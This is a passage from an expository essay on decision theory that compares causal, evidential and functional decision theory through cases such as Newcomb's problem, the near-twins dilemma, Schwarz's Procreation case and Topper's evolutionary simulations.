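A more ingenious suggestion is that Fiona should imagine that she *is* the ideal theory. The other agent's version depends on the ideal, so Fiona would then have some influence over it. Kollin argues that this fails if both agents do it. Each expects her opponent to cooperate, because the opponent, who is only imagining that she is the ideal theory, will believe she is facing another ideal agent. Each therefore concludes that she can safely exploit the other, and both defect.

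Kollin admits that conditioning can fail too. If the agents start from rough principles and develop them separately, instead of working back from a shared ideal, their choices may be only weakly correlated. They may also lack the computing power to notice the correlation. He claims only that anyone who wants agents to cooperate reliably with similar opponents has a reason to prefer conditioning, not that either theory is better in a neutral sense. He is also unsure whether the argument extends to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor approximates the agent's own version of the theory, the prediction does depend on that version, and Fiona takes one box.

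A commenter on the post replies that Kollin takes the rules about logical variables too seriously. People add these variables to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide, and different agents can reasonably use different ones. Fiona could therefore use a single variable for "how agents like us reason about this dilemma" and let both acts depend on it, which would lead her to cooperate.

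This reply preserves the verdict, but it makes FDT harder to tell apart from its evidential variant. If Fiona decides which acts share a variable by how well they correlate, her interventions will reproduce those correlations. To keep the theories distinct, she needs another test for which correlations count as dependence, and she has to accept its implications for near-twins.

### What would settle the question

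To show that intervening differs from conditioning and is better, a case would have to rule out every other explanation of the disagreement. The agent would have to evaluate whole policies, so that neither updating nor double counting could explain it. She would also have to see herself as choosing an output, so that slips and impulses were irrelevant. Some fact that influences that output would still have to affect her winnings by another route, and the output would have to remain correlated with that fact after she considered everything she knew about her own reasoning. Unlike the correlation in the original smoking lesion, this one would also have to remain in a population where everyone followed her theory.

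Both theories would need to give definite values, and both sides would have to agree beforehand that the upstream fact doesn't depend on the agent's output. Otherwise, FDT's proponents could redraw the graph after seeing which verdict they liked. The existing candidates fall short in different ways:

| Case | Who seems to do better | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor who reads a gene** | The agent who intervenes | The correlation may vanish if she can infer her gene from her inclinations |
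| **Demski's robots** | The agent who intervenes | The robots can't know their own desires |
| **Proof about dying or burning $10** | The agent who intervenes | An agent who ignores observations might never find such a proof |
| **Troll Bridge** | The agent who intervenes | It is debatable whether staying put is a mistake, and the agent acts only on proofs |
| **Near-twins** | The agent who conditions | The two sides disagree about whether one agent's choice depends on the other's algorithm |

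*Troll Bridge* comes closest to a counterexample, because the correlation involves the agent's output and arises from her self-knowledge. A version in which she acted on probabilities, and in which not crossing was plainly wrong, would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that functional decision theory collapses into evidential decision theory.

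## Can the three theories be ranked by how well their followers do?

One could give Eve (EDT), Carl (CDT) and Fiona (FDT) the same problems and count their winnings instead of arguing about which graph is right. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of comparison when they say that FDT outperforms both rivals. They extend an argument that one-boxers had long used against causal theorists.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

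In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up far richer on average than people who take both. One-boxers therefore taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" (Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*).

Causal theorists such as Lewis answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They say one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave nearly all of them better options, and that they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He thinks this distinction answers the old argument against CDT, but he constructs a similar argument against EDT and considers it sound.

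Greene doesn't think the wealth of EDT's followers vindicates the theory either, because their success doesn't generalise. When the boxes are transparent, Eve takes both and usually leaves with only $1,000. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to make its followers rich whether or not the boxes are transparent. On this approach, decision theorists invent theories and then test them, as pharmaceutical scientists do with medicines.

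The causal theorist can repeat her answer about opportunities when the boxes are transparent, but that answer helps her less if she loses money she already had. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which a follower of CDT voluntarily accepts an expected loss, and they extend it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss.

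### Fair problems

Any theory does badly in a world that punishes its followers. The Substack essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. The transparent-box problem counts as fair because the predictor responds to what the agent would do if she saw a full box.

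Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness formally, because a problem whose payoffs depend only on behaviour can still put one particular agent at a disadvantage. Suppose there are two buttons, and a prize goes to anyone who presses a different button from Fiona. The prize depends only on which button a person presses, but Fiona can never win it.

Abram Demski concedes, in a comment on MacAskill's critique of FDT, that the FDT paper should have included a setting in which fairness has a precise meaning. He suggests one-player games drawn as trees of moves, chance events and payoffs. The payoffs in such a tree can't depend on the player's theory, so every problem in this form is fair. Demski takes the claim that FDT does better to mean that its followers choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the game.

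But the best strategy depends on how the tree is drawn. In Newcomb's problem, it is to take one box if the forecast is one of the player's own moves, which she makes without knowing whether she is the real person or the prediction, and to take both if the forecast is a chance event. So Demski's proposal makes fairness precise only after one has settled what Carl and Fiona disagree about.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a similar problem with the word "depends". He points out that if evidential dependence counts, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal theorist can say that even the ordinary Newcomb problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on the contents of a box that she can't affect. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading of "depends" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he says that reading is tailored to FDT.

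When the predictor reads a gene, the ranking depends heavily on how the question is interpreted. Suppose that 95% of EDT agents and 5% of FDT agents have the variant that leads the predictor to fill the box. The Eves take one box and average $950,000, while the Fionas take both and average $51,000. Fiona can object that this comparison is unfair because her output doesn't influence her genes. Carl makes the same objection about Newcomb's problem, since his act doesn't influence the prediction.

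### Looking for a neutral measure

Caspar Oesterheld argues that each theory defines expected performance in its own way. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher expected payoff than two-boxing by Eve's method of calculation, but a lower one by Carl's. Each recommends the act that does best by their own method, so neither can persuade the other by pointing to the result.

Comparing how much money agents actually make looks more neutral, but it still requires choosing which agents to compare. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a forum post, lists eight questions that "which theory performs better?" could mean. One is how well agents do when their programming inclines them to adopt a given theory. Another is how well agents do when their programmers follow a given theory. These questions can have different answers, because a programmer who follows one theory may produce a successful agent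 by building a different theory into it.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* suggests that EDT's followers can do better on average than FDT's in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. This doesn't follow unless people with the lesion are less likely to become evidential theorists. If half of each group has the lesion, both groups have the same death rate, and FDT's followers do better on average because those with the lesion also enjoy smoking. The Substack essay is more convincing when it argues that FDT's proponents can't appeal to average wealth only when it favours them.

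Schwarz thinks FDT agents do worse in a case he calls *Procreation*. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not at all. Fiona, who follows FDT, therefore has the child and is miserable, while Carl, who follows CDT, stays childless and happy.

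One commenter on Schwarz's post objects that Fiona's father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on it, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replies that Fiona only needs some reason to believe that he did. Another commenter says the comparison is unfair because Carl chooses between a good life and a bad one, while Fiona chooses between a bad life and none. That describes the case well, but causal theorists give the same reply when asked "why aren't you rich?" If a difference in opportunities makes the comparison unfair here, one-boxers need to explain why it doesn't also make the comparison unfair in Newcomb's problem.

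Perhaps no one theory does best everywhere. *Which decision theory should we use?*, another forum post, raises this possibility through an analogy with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no strategy is best against every opponent. Against an opponent who always defects, it is best to defect in every round. But if the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then never again, defecting in the first round does worse than cooperating.

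### Bodies and algorithms

Kollin, who devised the case of the near-twins, rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that in CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually present them, the agent is a physical chooser, whereas in FDT she is an algorithm. A decision problem includes an agent, so on his view the theories apply to different decision problems. If Fiona *is* the algorithm, the person in the other cell of the twin dilemma is also Fiona, whereas Carl's twin is a different person from Carl.

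Kollin invents "genetic decision theory", in which an agent is whatever shares her genes, to show that success can't justify a description of the agent. Its followers cooperate with their identical twins. They do very well by the theory's own description of the problem, but nobody would take this as evidence that a person is her genome. Kollin would first decide what an agent is and then compare theories that share that description. Updateless CDT and FDT would then count as one theory applied to two kinds of agent. He compares them to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which creatures are conscious.

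A commenter replies that one can test the genetic description and find it wrong. If two people share their genes but follow different decision theories, the genetic theorist cooperates and the other person defects. Kollin agrees that the description is bad and says this is his point. It is bad because it is inaccurate about what the twin will do, and one can debate accuracy directly without ranking decision theories.

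Another commenter proposes testing all the theories in a simulated world full of predictors, police and drivers to see which does best. The reply is that the result depends on how often each situation comes up, unless one theory never does worse than the others and sometimes does better. Kollin adds that FDT agents would be worse off in a world full of *Procreation* problems, but better off in the long run in one full of counterfactual muggings.

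Kollin is right that the twin dilemma tests how the theories describe the agent, but the results can still be compared. Two cooperating twins leave with far more money than two defecting ones, whether an onlooker counts them as two bodies or one algorithm. The payoffs can show that Carl's way of describing himself loses him money in this problem, but not that it is false.

### Theories that recommend themselves

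Demski thinks there is an asymmetry between the theories even without a neutral measure. Judging by their own standards, Carl and Eve would often install something like FDT to handle later problems, whereas Fiona would keep FDT. If followers of all three theories would choose the same theory, that seems to be a reason to prefer it.

The agreement is less complete than this suggests. Carl's replacement, called "Son-of-CDT", would still ignore any link between its choices and predictions made from information gathered before the change. No one has proved that FDT always endorses itself. Demski does not commit to the claim that it is a stable point of this kind, and says it may not be the only one. Schwarz notes that in a world that gives FDT agents worse options, an engineer would be wise not to build one, and Fiona would have reason to stop being one.

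Self-endorsement is also easy to achieve. The rule "always choose the left-hand option, and never change this rule" endorses itself but is a terrible guide to action. So the test could at most count against theories that fail it.

Many causal theorists deny even that. They propose CDT as a criterion for whether an act is rational, and building an agent is an act. If a one-boxing machine would earn its owner more, CDT recommends building one. The machine's later choice to leave $1,000 behind can still be irrational by the same criterion. MacAskill makes this distinction in his critique and suggests that FDT's proponents are really looking for the best decision procedure, in which case FDT and CDT aren't rivals. Paul Christiano similarly says most causal theorists would agree that if they could stop doing the right thing, they should.

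*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* sharpens the distinction with an example in which everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes a sleeper only if he forecasts that she will cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. Suppose she wakes up and thirty years pass. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg if being awake is worth enough to her. The essay grants that this disposition was useful to have, but denies that acting on it is rational once she knows she is awake. The problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with cutting off the leg in place of paying the driver, so like the bomb case it tests FDT's updatelessness.

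FDT's defenders reply that the essay assumes CDT when it counts only the benefits still to come, and that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also object to separate standards for people and machines, arguing that the rules of good decision-making should be the same for a brain and a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. But CDT already applies one criterion to both. It evaluates building an agent separately from what that agent later does, and a person who trains herself to keep promises can separate the training from her later choices in the same way.

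The discussion of the essay also covers the case of an employer who will let somebody work in her house only if she predicts that he won't steal. Since a CDT agent would steal once he was inside, it seems that he should decide to follow FDT before she makes her prediction. A commenter asks why he can adopt a new decision theory but can't bind himself in some other way, such as by resolving not to steal. If both are possible, the case shows only that he needs some way to make himself trustworthy.

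### Topper's evolutionary model

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tries to settle the question by simulation. In each generation, agents play a game many times. The program then copies 1% of them, removes 1%, and changes 0.1% to a random type. High scorers are more likely to be copied, and low scorers are more likely to be removed. He leaves EDT out because of its problems and unpopularity, so the simulation mainly compares FDT with CDT.

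Topper's first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. The two players in each game get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 1. One third of the agents follow FDT, one third always cooperate, and one third always defect, as CDT agents would. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice.

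An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" values cooperating at 6.16 and defecting at 4.30, so she cooperates. After either other signal, she defects. In the first generation, this earns FDT agents 6.8 per game on average, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT then takes over the population. It also does so in all six runs with random payoffs, and even when CDT starts with a large majority, as long as mutation keeps producing new FDT agents. If the signal is right no more than about 60% of the time, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents.

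These results don't favour FDT over EDT, because selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasoning. An EDT agent who took her own choice as evidence of what others like her do on the same signal would make the same calculation and earn the same 6.8. A simple creature with no decision theory would also earn 6.8 if it cooperated whenever it received the signal for its own type.

Topper's second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small prize is 1,000, the large one is 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT spreads so fast that it makes no difference after 200 generations if everyone starts out following CDT. One can work out why from the prizes:

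| | Fiona (FDT) | Carl (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| **Large prize present** | 10,000, in 99% of rounds | 11,000, in 1% of rounds |
| **Large prize absent** | 1,000, in 1% of rounds | 1,000, in 99% of rounds |
| **Average over all rounds** | 9,910 | 1,100 |

Carl does at least as well as Fiona whatever he sees, but much worse overall. The program copies agents according to their scores over all rounds, so FDT wins. A causal theorist never denied that it would, but she holds that an agent who can already see the large prize should choose by the first row. The simulation can't show that she is wrong, because Topper built the bottom row into the reproduction rule.

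In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. However, Topper has the CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, while the FDT agents account for everyone. He concedes that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to have accurate beliefs about other CDT agents. If both groups had such beliefs, both would correctly guess 20 in the first round. The game therefore tests a handicap in the CDT agents' beliefs, not their decision theory.

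A different way of rewarding success can also favour a different theory. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent who learns by repeating whatever has worked well ends up following EDT. With transparent boxes, a learner who kept separate records for full and empty boxes would find that, when the box was full, taking both had paid 11,000 and taking one had paid 10,000. She would learn to take both, although selection in Topper's model favours agents who take one.

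Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But he says evolution could have produced cooperation by changing what agents want. If a CDT agent cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, she stays silent, and if she is proud enough, she refuses to pay a blackmailer. He would rather build such an agent than a selfish one that follows FDT. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

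A later exchange under Schwarz's post raises a possible problem for this answer. Three pilots with the same information control a plane by majority vote. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has impaired one of them, in which case they should divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that one of them is impaired. A CDT pilot therefore votes to divert. The others reason the same way, so a plane with three healthy pilots diverts. Eve and Fiona both vote to continue, for the same reasons that they cooperate with a twin. Schwarz calls CDT's apparent verdict perplexing at first glance and grants that the situation would be fairly easy to set up. Making the pilots care more about one another wouldn't help, since they already want the same thing.
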